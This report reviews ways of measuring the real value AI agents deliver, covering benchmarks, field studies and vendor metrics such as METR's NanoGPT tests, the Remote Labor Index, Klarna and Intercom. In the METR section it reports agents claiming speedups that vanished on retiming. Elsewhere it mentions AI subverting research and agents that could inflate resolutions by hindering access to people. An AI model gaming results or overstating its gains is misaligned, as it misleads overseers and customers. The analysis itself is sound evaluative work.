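One way to avoid counting code is to measure how much an agent improves a result and compare the cost with that of human work. METR proposes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people would improve the result by the same amount. Agents tend to find the easy improvements cheaply and then find few others, so they do better than people on budgets below the horizon and worse on budgets above it.

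METR estimated expenditure horizons for agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Answers from two frequent contributors imply about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran agents on a March 2026 record, which trained the model in under 86 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated horizons between zero and $3,000, depending on which model ran the agent. At the human rate of roughly $2,500 for each 1%, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2%.

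The agents recorded more progress than they made. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest time will sometimes pick a run that was fast by chance. When METR retimed the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the improvement disappeared. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but only about 70% of the best models' changes met the contest maintainer's standard for merging.

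These results look very different from one of Anthropic's. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Mythos Preview may be better than the models METR tested, but the starting code also matters. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person could make its code four times as fast in four to eight hours, so large improvements were still possible. People had already spent years speeding up NanoGPT, which makes it more like the well-optimised code that AI companies use to train their best models.

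METR's estimate has its own weaknesses. Its figure for the cost of human work rests largely on two interviews, and an AI company may have trained its models on this contest. METR also gave its agents continuous use of expensive machines, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs, so a better setup could achieve the same gains for less. Most importantly, METR measured agents working alone, while researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI work with agents. METR would like to compare people with and without AI on such problems, but says this is hard to organise.

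### Proposed metrics for AI companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Some measure how much of the work AI does. These include the number of researchers, the share of spending that goes to computing instead of people, and how researchers divide their time. Others measure whether people still have control, including how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what permissions agents have, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process.

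Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, because none of them perfectly tracks automation or its effects. For example, AI taking a larger part in important decisions while people find more defects in its work is more worrying than either change alone. Staff surveys and evaluations could also compare safety teams with teams that make models more capable, to find out whether AI speeds up one more than the other. They suggest that governments collect commercially sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish industry totals.

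OpenAI's November report covers part of this list, including agent use relative to labour costs and a record of where researchers direct their effort. EconoTimes reports that contributions classified as safety and alignment work, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September, though OpenAI calls this a proxy for where effort went, not a full count of hours. That record sorts effort by research area. To test Kwa's conversion, a company would also have to record how much time goes to writing code, reviewing it, planning, and waiting for results.

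The most demanding proposal is to count the errors that human review missed in past work. Anthropic did a limited version of this when it tested its automated reviewer on old incidents. A fuller version would include research mistakes, such as a faulty experiment that led a team to drop a good idea. Such mistakes may never cause an outage, so a company would have to look for them.

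## AI in customer service, office work and hiring

Companies often have good records of what happens after someone in customer service, office work or hiring finishes a task. They can see whether a customer complains again, whether a new employee is still there a month later, and what each worker earns. Four large field studies use records like these but differ in how far beyond the finished task they track results.

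| Setting | Who had AI | Measures closest to value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | staff at one company, in stages | problems solved per hour, customer satisfaction |
| Office software | a random half of the workers in a trial at 66 firms | time on email and meetings, documents finished |
| Job interviews | a random group of applicants for call-centre jobs | new staff who stay at least a month |
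| Danish workplaces | workers and employers who chose to use it | pay and hours in official records |

Most of this evidence concerns assistants that suggest or draft text for a person. But the voice agents in the interview study and the customer-service agent the payments company Klarna introduced in 2024 hold whole conversations on their own. Agents that carry out long office tasks are newer, and companies' figures on them mostly measure activity, such as the number of output tokens generated for OpenAI's legal staff.

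### Problems solved per hour in customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during a chat, and the worker could use, edit or ignore them. The staged introduction let the researchers compare workers who had the assistant with workers who were still waiting for it. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average.

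This is a better measure than chats per hour, which a worker can raise by hurrying customers off. But, as with closed tickets, the count may include customers who gave up, so the researchers also checked satisfaction scores. These stayed about the same on average, which suggests the extra speed didn't come from treating people worse.

The average hides a difference between workers. Less experienced and less skilled people became faster and gave better service. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. A company that looked only at problems solved per hour would see an improvement in both groups.

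The data come from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT and today's agents, when the assistant ran on a version of GPT-3. They cover people who got suggestions from a weak model, so they don't show what happens when a strong model answers the customer alone.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, shows a similar pattern. The lowest-performing fifth of workers followed 39% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for the highest-performing fifth. Among workers who had the tool, the average customer rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98 for the lowest fifth and fell from 4.01 to 3.85 for the highest fifth.

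Some of this would probably have happened without AI. A worker can land in the bottom group partly because of a run of difficult customers, and will then tend to do better afterwards with or without the tool. Workers in the top group may likewise have been partly lucky and tend to do worse afterwards, and their fall is small enough for luck to explain all of it. The rise in the bottom group is much larger, but a comparison with the ratings of similar workers without the tool is a better way to estimate how much of it came from AI.

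### Copilot and the time people spend on email

Most office jobs don't have a unit of output as clear as a solved problem, so *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how people spent their time. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. About half the workers, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. (GitHub Copilot, which is for programmers, is a different product.) The researchers, most of whom work for Microsoft, used six months of the software's activity records.

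Many people who received Copilot rarely opened it, and the average worker used it in 41% of weeks. The table therefore gives both the average effect on everyone who got access and the effect of regular use, meaning use in at least half the weeks. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Average before | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
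| Hours a week on email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Email conversations replied to each week | 13.56 | −0.10* | −0.24* |
| Hours a week in online meetings | 5.22 | +0.08* | +0.19* |
| Hours a week in Word | 1.63 | +0.11* | +0.24* |
| Documents completed each week | 0.76 | +0.03* | +0.07* |
| Hours from start to finish of a shared document | 288 | −42 | −73 |

The 3.56-hour estimate for regular use assumes that the whole difference between the two groups came from people who became regular users because they got a licence. If occasional users also saved time, the estimate is too high. The 1.29-hour estimate doesn't depend on that assumption.

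Workers spent less time on email but handled about as many conversations as before. Meetings didn't get shorter, although workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their inbox on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, raises another possibility, that automatic summaries made meetings more useful and people moved more work into them. The first explanation fits better because the kinds of meetings people attended hardly changed.

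Spending an hour less on email has value only if the worker does something useful with the time or enjoys the rest. In the records, workers had 1.44 more hours a week of "concentration time", defined as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email activity. But spending less time on email creates such blocks almost automatically, whatever the worker does in them. The number of completed documents barely changed. The researchers couldn't see the content of the work, so they counted an email that settled a question the same as one that confused its reader.

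The trial's time measure may also exaggerate the saving. It treats a stretch of email work as continuing until 15 minutes pass without the worker opening another message. It therefore records someone who opens one every ten minutes all morning as spending the whole morning on email, even if they do other things in between. If Copilot encouraged people to read their messages in batches, measured email time would fall by more than the time they saved. Workers with Copilot did concentrate their email into fewer sessions.

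The trial also leaves out most of any extra time people spent reading messages written with Copilot. The median worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who had it too. If Copilot made messages longer, most of their readers were outside the group whose time savings the trial measured. Some may have been in the comparison group, where their extra reading would have made Copilot look better.

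One clearer benefit for workers was less time spent on email outside working hours. People with access spent 0.3 fewer hours a week on it, and regular users spent 0.8 fewer. An employer that counts documents would miss this benefit.

### AI interviewers and the staff they help to hire

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm hiring call-centre staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the study randomised 67,056 eligible applicants, and the main comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660 of them.

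Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it after 30 days. All three figures compare shares of everyone who applied. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants interviewed by recruiters, 100 get an offer, 60 start and 40 are still there a month later. With AI interviewers, the numbers would be 112, 71 and 47. In both groups, about two-thirds of those who start are still there after a month. So the AI interviews seem to have found more suitable people, but the average new employee was no more likely to stay.

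The constant share also makes it unlikely that recruiters lowered their standards for applicants they had not interviewed themselves. If they had, more of the new staff would probably have quit or lost their jobs in the first weeks. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* notes that dismissals did not differ significantly between the groups.

Retention is much harder to inflate than the number of interviews completed. A company can double its interviews by running the software more often, and a recruiter can raise the number of offers by being less selective. To count as retained, an applicant has to accept the job and keep coming to work for a month, and the employer has to keep paying them. Neither the voice agent nor the recruiter controls those decisions.

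Companies can still manipulate retention, for example by paying a bonus on the thirtieth day or delaying dismissals until the thirty-first, and a poor worker may stay for years. The most useful addition in the revised paper is therefore a check on performance, in which Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They also analysed the transcripts and found that the AI's interviews varied less in structure than the recruiters', and that this was associated with more information relevant to hiring.

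Recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of those interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The longer review may not matter much, since recruiters no longer conduct the interview. If a recruiter used to spend 20 minutes interviewing and five reviewing, a ten-minute review would still save 15 minutes per applicant. The saving would be smaller for short interviews or long reviews.

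The gain from using AI for every applicant could also be smaller than the trial suggests. If the employers had a fixed number of jobs, each extra person hired from the AI group took a place that someone from the other group might have filled. A firm that used AI for every applicant would then fill the same jobs from fewer applicants, which would save recruitment costs but not produce 17% more staff. The study covers only one recruitment firm and one kind of job, where employers need many people with similar skills and interviews are easy to standardise.

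Professional recruiters expected worse results from AI interviews than the interviews produced. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that about half of the recruiters surveyed thought people hired after an AI interview would be less likely to stay. The experts METR asked about its first trial were too optimistic about AI, so professional opinion is a poor substitute for measurement.

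### Time savings and pay in Denmark

If AI saves workers a lot of time, the effect might eventually appear in their pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for this effect in Denmark, where they could link survey answers to monthly official records of pay and hours. Their survey in late 2024 covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, accounting, customer support and teaching.

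Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own version and offered training, 93% of workers reported having used one at work and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. The average saving across users was much smaller, at 3% of working time in an earlier version of the paper (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025).

The researchers then compared how the pay of users and non-users changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After accounting for earlier pay gaps between the groups, they found that AI had no measurable effect on pay or recorded hours up to December 2024, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or among people who said they saved over an hour a day. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots did earn about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users about 4% more, but both gaps existed before ChatGPT. People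 who were already doing well were more likely to adopt the tools, as the more active developers were with GitHub's Copilot.

Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also changed no differently from hours at other workplaces, to within 2%. These Danish employers were still paying for about the same number of hours, so a manager who multiplied reported hours saved by the hourly wage could present a cost saving that had not occurred.

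The time savings may still have been real. The study could detect a 3% gain only if most of it reached workers' pay. If half did, pay would rise by 1.5%, which the study couldn't distinguish from zero. Employers may have kept the gain as profit, customers may have received better service, or workers may have had an easier day for the same pay. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they couldn't check profits or revenue.

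The result is harder to explain among workers who report saving a lot of time. An hour a day is about 13% of Denmark's usual 37-hour working week, so if even a third of that gain were passed on to workers, their pay would rise by more than 4%. The estimates for this smaller group are less precise, but they show no sign of such a rise. Either employers don't reward this kind of gain, perhaps because they can't see it, or the workers overestimate it.

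Most of the saved time went back into work. Among users, 85% said they spent at least some of it on other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Hours would therefore stay the same even if people got more done. Whether the employer gained depends on what those other tasks were worth, a question Anthropic's survey of its own staff also left open.

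The comparison also measures only how users fared relative to non-users, so it would miss any effect that reached both groups equally. Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think such effects were small, one of which is that 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay (as did 97.7% of users). The study can therefore rule out a rapid, general change in pay or hours from chatbots in these Danish jobs by the end of 2024. It can't show what agents have done since, or what the work was worth.

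One recorded difference was that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation. The pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other employed people. Chatbots may have helped them learn an unfamiliar job, or people who had just changed jobs may have found chatbots more useful. Too few people moved to affect average pay.

Newer American data suggest that how a company uses AI may matter more for employment than whether its workers use it. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 66% of the firms used AI to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. Firms that built AI into whole business functions or invested in changing their operations were more likely to have shrinking employment. After the researchers accounted for that, workers' own use of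 AI for particular tasks was not linked to shrinking employment. These are correlations, and a firm in trouble may both cut staff and turn to AI, but they are a reason not to extend the Danish result to companies that hand whole jobs to agents.

### Work passed on to colleagues

A time-saving tool can move work from one person to another. Suppose an analyst uses AI to write a report in half an hour instead of three hours. The report is long and vague, and five colleagues each spend 40 minutes working out what it means. The analyst has saved two and a half hours and the colleagues have lost three hours and 20 minutes. A company that logs only the analyst's time would record a gain, even though its staff lost 50 minutes overall.

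In September 2025 BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and Stanford's Social Media Lab gave the name "workslop" to "AI-generated work content that masquerades as good work" but doesn't advance the task (Fortune, 2025). BetterUp surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers, and 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Each incident took about two hours to sort out. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

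About 40% of AI-generated workslop came from colleagues at the same level and 18% went from staff to their managers, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Managers also reported receiving it more often than other workers (54% versus 38.5%), according to BetterUp's own summary.

These figures are weak evidence of how much time companies lose. Recipients judged for themselves whether AI had written a document, and the definition covers only bad documents. The published results don't compare these with bad documents that people wrote without AI, which were already common in offices before 2022. The two-hour figure is based on recipients' memory. BetterUp's pages also give different sample sizes, one of which is 1,004.

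The cost figures also need care. At $186 a month for every employee, a company of 10,000 would lose $22 million a year. The $9 million follows only if the $186 applies only to the 40% who received workslop. Respondents' estimate that 15.4% of all the work they received was workslop is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. If 60% of them had received none in the past month, the others would have to put the share at nearly two-fifths on average. The 15.4% may cover only people who had received some, or respondents may have been guessing.

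Even a reliable total would not be a net cost, because it leaves out the time senders saved. If a sender saves three hours and the recipient loses two, the company gains an hour, even though the recipient has good reason to be annoyed. The survey does show that many office workers believe they are cleaning up after other people's AI use. A company could check whether they are right by timing both the writer and the readers of the same documents.

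The Danish survey asked a less leading question, about new work of any kind created by chatbots. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 4% reported some. The figure was 10% among teachers who had never used one, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use. Reviewing AI output and checking that it followed the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described. The paper came out in 2026, but these answers are from late 2024 and don't show how many hours the new work took.

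In the Copilot trial, the companion report found that workers with access opened other people's documents more often. That could mean that Copilot made reading easier, or that there was more to read. Software companies have better records of work shifting onto colleagues, because their code review systems log who handled each change and when. Ordinary offices have no such log for slide decks or memos. Researchers used the code review records to detect slower reviews of AI-written changes at the company that told its engineers to double their output.

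### Klarna's customer-service agent

Klarna is the best-known example of a company that published its activity metrics early and later had second thoughts about quality. In February 2024, a month after introducing an AI agent for customer service, Klarna (2024) announced that the agent had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied as they were with human staff, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that problems were resolved in under two minutes instead of 11. The company expected the agent to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

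Some of these figures reflect delivered value much better than a count of conversations does. A customer who doesn't have to write again probably had the problem solved, and the satisfaction score comes from customers themselves.

The comparison with human staff is the weak point, because Klarna's announcement doesn't separate simple questions from difficult ones. If the agent mostly took simple questions and passed the difficult ones to people, its conversations would be shorter even if it worked no faster than a person on the same question. Its satisfaction scores should also have been higher, because a customer who asks when a payment is due is easier to please than one disputing a fraudulent charge. Equal scores could therefore mean that the agent did worse than people would have on the same questions.

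The figure of 700 staff is also hard to reconstruct. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for some 2,600 people. The figure would be 700 only if each conversation replaced about three minutes of someone's time. Klarna may have allowed for staff who handle several chats at once, for time customers spent waiting, or for easy questions. The expected $40 million comes to about $57,000 for each of the 700, so it may be little more than the staffing estimate converted into dollars.

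Fortune (2024) reported that the apparent success of Klarna's AI agent had changed how the company hired, and that prospects there were poor for anyone who wasn't an engineer.

In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, said that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. He said that Klarna had given cost too much weight when organising the work, which lowered quality, and that he wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. Klarna kept the AI agent, so it was correcting how much it relied on the agent rather than admitting that the agent had failed.

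Siemiatkowski's explanation is the company's own, and Klarna hasn't published figures showing how far quality fell or for which customers. But the first-month announcement couldn't have revealed such a fall if it was concentrated in difficult cases, or if dissatisfied customers took longer than a month to leave. The risk of missing a fall in quality is greater where a supplier charges for each query its agent resolves, because the supplier then earns more when a doubtful case counts as solved. Klarna would have had a much better estimate of the agent's value if it had sent a random share of similar queries to human staff and followed both groups of customers for several months.

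## Counting accepted projects, engineering hours and paid resolutions

Within a month, Klarna could count its agent's conversations but not the customers it had helped. Other organisations have tried to count finished work instead, measuring how many freelance projects a client would accept, how many hours of human labour an agent's output represents, and how many customer queries the agent resolves. These counts are harder to inflate than tokens or commits, but each can still rise without an equal rise in value.

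### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from freelance projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The researchers, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, hired 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After screening the samples and adding a few projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, including animations, 3D models, floor plans, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633.

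Each project has a brief, a set of input files and a professional's finished work. In one, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different cut, with a 3D model and realistic images. The agent gets the brief and the files. Three judges compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

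The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work failed, and two judges who each rejected 97% of it at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' checks are better evidence that the judgments were sound. They re-examined every success, and two of them rejudged 50 randomly chosen projects and found no work that the judges had wrongly rejected.

The standard is demanding in that the researchers kept only projects the professional had completed successfully, so the human score is 100% by design. Real freelancers sometimes deliver poor work, just as some human patches failed to satisfy METR's maintainers. The judges also knew which work came from the agent.

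### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. These were cheaper than average, together worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. The following summer, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 17.9% for the model's previous version and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

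The rise comes partly from better models and partly from spending more on each attempt. In 2025 no attempt cost more than $30, and some agents had a default limit of one hour. By the summer of 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. A second agent also criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The improvement is still real, because a company can use the same methods.

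An agent can raise its score without doing better work if the judges don't look closely. One project asked for a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but a judge who opened the 3D model, and only such a judge, would see that it was crude and misshapen.

The Center also built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched the human judges' 3.3%. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An automated judge may therefore be good enough to show which agent is better, but a company that used this one to decide how much work to hand over would expect two to three times as many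 acceptable projects as it got.

### Client dialogue, revision and choice of project

The agents' instructions include the sentence "Do not ask any questions." Before the test, the researchers asked the freelancers for missing details and rewrote the briefs so that each contained everything an agent needed. Real clients often don't know exactly what they want, and finding out is part of a freelancer's job. The benchmark also excludes work that requires a team or regular contact with a client, such as tutoring and project management.

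Agents can't revise their work after client feedback either, which probably makes them look worse than they would in practice. In the 2025 tests, 17.6% of the agents' deliveries had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. A client who received a file that wouldn't open would ask for another one, and that might have been enough to fix some of these failures.

Most importantly, someone had already decided that each project was worth doing, so an agent can't raise its benchmark score by inventing easy jobs. But this also means that the score can't show whether a company with cheap agents will choose worthwhile projects. Staff often use agents for low-value work just because it has become cheap.

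The 41.3% is also not the share of all remote work that agents can do. The researchers left out most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them, which lowers the score. Leaving out work with clients and colleagues probably raises it. When Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, which requires them to gather context for themselves, the results were less impressive. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Claude Fable 5.2 and five other models all fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

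### METR's estimates from transcripts

Most work inside a company has no market price. A common substitute is an estimate of how many hours a skilled person would need to do the work without AI. METR used this method in its study of its staff's Claude Code transcripts, and other organisations have since adapted it.

One model shortens the record of a session but keeps the code changes. Another model then estimates how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the parts that succeeded. Its instructions are to ignore failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up the agent. METR measures the staff member's own time by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. If the model estimates ten hours of work and the person was active in 12 such periods, or two hours, the time saving is fivefold.

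METR compared the model's estimates with 34 made by its own staff. The model was usually within a factor of two or three, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83. This suggests the model can tell long tasks from short ones, but its hours could still be wrong, because doubling all of its estimates would leave the correlation unchanged. The model gave a higher figure than the person in most of the 34 cases, partly because it tends to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining.

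### Epoch's estimates for OpenAI's Codex

Epoch AI applied the method to merged code instead of transcripts. It examined 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. Three models estimated how long one experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need to produce each change without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then split each pull request's hours among the days when people committed code to it, and added up each day's hours for 41 core contributors.

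In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these contributors' active days contained at least 24 hours of estimated work, more than anyone could do by hand in a day. Epoch compares this with 2% a year earlier, but that figure represents two days out of 101. The second half of 2025 is a better baseline because it covers 1,000 days, about 1% of which reached that level.

The three models ranked the changes by size in a similar order but gave different estimates of how big they were. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch had no human estimates to compare them with, and METR's check doesn't apply because Epoch gave its models the finished code but not the session that produced it. When Epoch repeated the estimates for 20 pull requests, giving the models more time to reason changed the median estimate by about 10%. Also giving them the full code and file-reading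 tools typically made no further difference. This shows that the estimates are stable, but they could all be too high.

Long-winded code can inflate the total because the models estimate the time needed to write exactly the change that was merged. If an agent writes 500 lines where an engineer would have written 50, the models estimate the time for 500. Commit dates can also make the total for a single day impossibly high, since someone who works on a change for three days but commits it only on the last appears to have done everything that day. Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved, partly because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

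### Cognition's productive engineering hours

Cognition gives its customers an estimate of the "productive engineering hours" that its agent Devin has delivered. According to Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), the system first discards unproductive sessions. A session that led to pull requests counts only if someone merged at least one of them. For sessions without a pull request, such as bug investigations, a model decides whether the work was useful. Another agent then estimates how many hours a person would have needed. The estimate excludes whatever the user had already worked out, so if the user supplies a full plan, it covers only the time needed to carry out that plan.

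To check the system, Cognition asked 126 users to estimate how long the work in 258 sessions would have taken without Devin. It used 25 of these sessions to develop the system and the other 233 to test it. The system's estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the users' estimates, calculated as in METR's study, and about half were within a factor of two. The number of lines changed was a much poorer guide, explaining 27% of the variation in users' estimates (on a logarithmic scale) for the sessions that had line counts, compared with 54% for the full system across all 233.

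The system's original estimates were too low compared with the users', so Cognition adjusted them with this formula:

*adjusted hours = 2.28 × (original hours)^0.923*

The adjustment raises an original estimate of two hours to about 4.3 hours. After it, the users' total was still 1.4 times the system's, and Cognition left that gap in place to keep its totals conservative.

Cognition's estimates are conservative only if its customers' own estimates were right. METR's model gave higher figures than METR's staff did, while Cognition's model gave lower figures than its customers did. Cognition's instructions to its model may be stricter, its customers may be more generous, or both. Some customers gave their estimates in interviews with Cognition, which sells the product, and the company acknowledges that this may have biased them. Neither organisation timed anyone doing the work without AI, and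 METR's first trial showed that developers' own impressions of time saved can be very wrong.

Cognition argues that errors cancel out over many sessions, but this is true only of random errors. The adjustment formula builds any tendency shared by most users into every estimate. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the estimates, since customers can multiply the hours by an engineer's pay and compare the result with their bill for Devin. It has published its method and error rates in unusual detail, which helps outsiders judge the figures, but a customer should still check a sample of its own sessions.

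Setting a target for productive hours would also give staff a reason to merge more. A session counts if one pull request is merged, even if reviewers rejected the others, and faults that appear after the merge don't reduce the total. For the invoice button, an accurate system would report the ten hours an engineer would have needed, worth $1,000 at $100 an hour. It would report the same figures even if no customer used the button and the company lost $440 on it.

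### When a customer's silence counts as a resolution

In customer service, some suppliers charge for results instead of tokens or licences. According to Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution*, Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each query its agent Fin resolves, while a query handled by a person costs roughly $10 to $15. If Fin fails and the customer asks for a person, Intercom doesn't charge for a resolution. This gives Intercom a reason to improve Fin that a price per token would not.

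However, customers don't have to confirm that Fin helped. In *What is considered a good Fin resolution rate?*, a thread on Intercom's forum, an Intercom support engineer explained that a query counts as resolved if the customer clicks "that helped", or if they leave without replying or asking anything else. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* calls the confirmed kind "hard" and the silent kind "soft". A participant in another thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, says a silent resolution is counted when the customer hasn't replied within 24 hours of Fin's last reply.

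Intercom has given conflicting accounts of the rule. At an event in May 2025, it said it wouldn't charge for a conversation if a member of staff replied after Fin. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* reports that Intercom later told bosbeest this was wrong, and that it charges whenever the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for more help. A company might therefore still pay for Fin's resolution after a member of its staff noticed a bad answer and corrected it.

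Suppose 1,000 customers of the accounting company write to an agent that works on these terms. Of these, 150 confirm that it helped, 350 stop replying and 500 ask for a person. The agent gets credit for 500 resolutions, and the company pays $495. If an employee would have cost $12 per query, the company appears to save $5,505.

Now suppose that 105 of the silent customers had given up. Sixty of them phone later and cost $12 each, or $720, which reduces the saving to $4,785. The other 45 never get an answer, and ten of them close accounts worth $300 each. If staff would have solved those ten customers' problems, the saving falls to $1,785, less than a third of the original figure. Most of the loss comes from the closed accounts, and a refund for the 105 false resolutions would recover only about $104.

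Intercom cancels the charge if a customer reopens the same conversation, even in a later billing period, according to an August 2026 forum thread, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*. As the title suggests, this may miss people who phone or email instead. The company could find many of them by matching its phone and email records with Fin's conversations, but customers who gave up would be harder to identify.

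An agent can also earn more resolutions by making it harder to reach a person, since more customers will then give up. Even genuine resolutions can increase because of an avoidable problem. If the accounting company sends out a confusing invoice, hundreds of customers may ask about it and get good answers. Rewriting the invoice would help everyone more, but it would reduce the number of resolutions.

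Changes in definitions can also change the figures. Fin's resolution rate is the number of conversations it resolves divided by the number it is involved in. Intercom now leaves out conversations in which Fin never had a chance to answer. If Fin resolves 500 of 1,000 conversations and had no chance to answer 100 of the others, its rate rises from 50% to 56%, although it has helped no more customers. The new definition is arguably a fairer measure of Fin's performance, but a company comparing rates from before and after the change could mistake the increase for an improvement.

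Intercom has also widened what it charges for, from resolutions to "outcomes". An outcome counts when Fin completes an action the company set it up to perform, even if a human agent takes part. This suits tasks that need a person's approval, but it makes the count a less direct measure of whether the customer's problem was solved.

### Salesforce's agentic work units

In February 2026 Salesforce, which sells business software and agents, introduced a count called the agentic work unit. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines a unit as one discrete task by an agent, such as processing a prompt, completing a chain of reasoning or using a tool. Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) describes the count much more ambitiously, as a way to measure output and impact instead of token use.

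By that definition, the unit is an activity metric. Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive. An agent that finds the customer's account, the order and the delivery date uses three tools, which counts as three units. If it opens the wrong account first and repeats all three steps, the count is six. Under Intercom's pricing, either version would count as one resolution at most, or none if the customer gave up during the delay and asked for a person.

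Salesforce has counted 3.8 billion units, including 1.6 billion in one quarter, 111% more than in the quarter before. This shows that customers are using its agents much more. Salesforce also expects tokens per unit to fall as its software improves, and presents this as more work for less cost. That may be true when an agent replaces a long chain of reasoning with a simple database query, but tokens per unit would also fall if an agent split one query into five small ones.

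### Which count comes nearest to net delivered value

The Remote Labor Index comes nearest to measuring value, because clients paid for most of the projects and people judge whether the agent's work would be acceptable. An estimate of human hours involves no buyer and no price for the result. A paid resolution involves a real customer, but the price is what the supplier charges, and the customer's silence can be counted as confirmation. If suppliers counted only confirmed resolutions, their figures would be much closer to measuring value, although they would leave out satisfied customers who didn't click to confirm.

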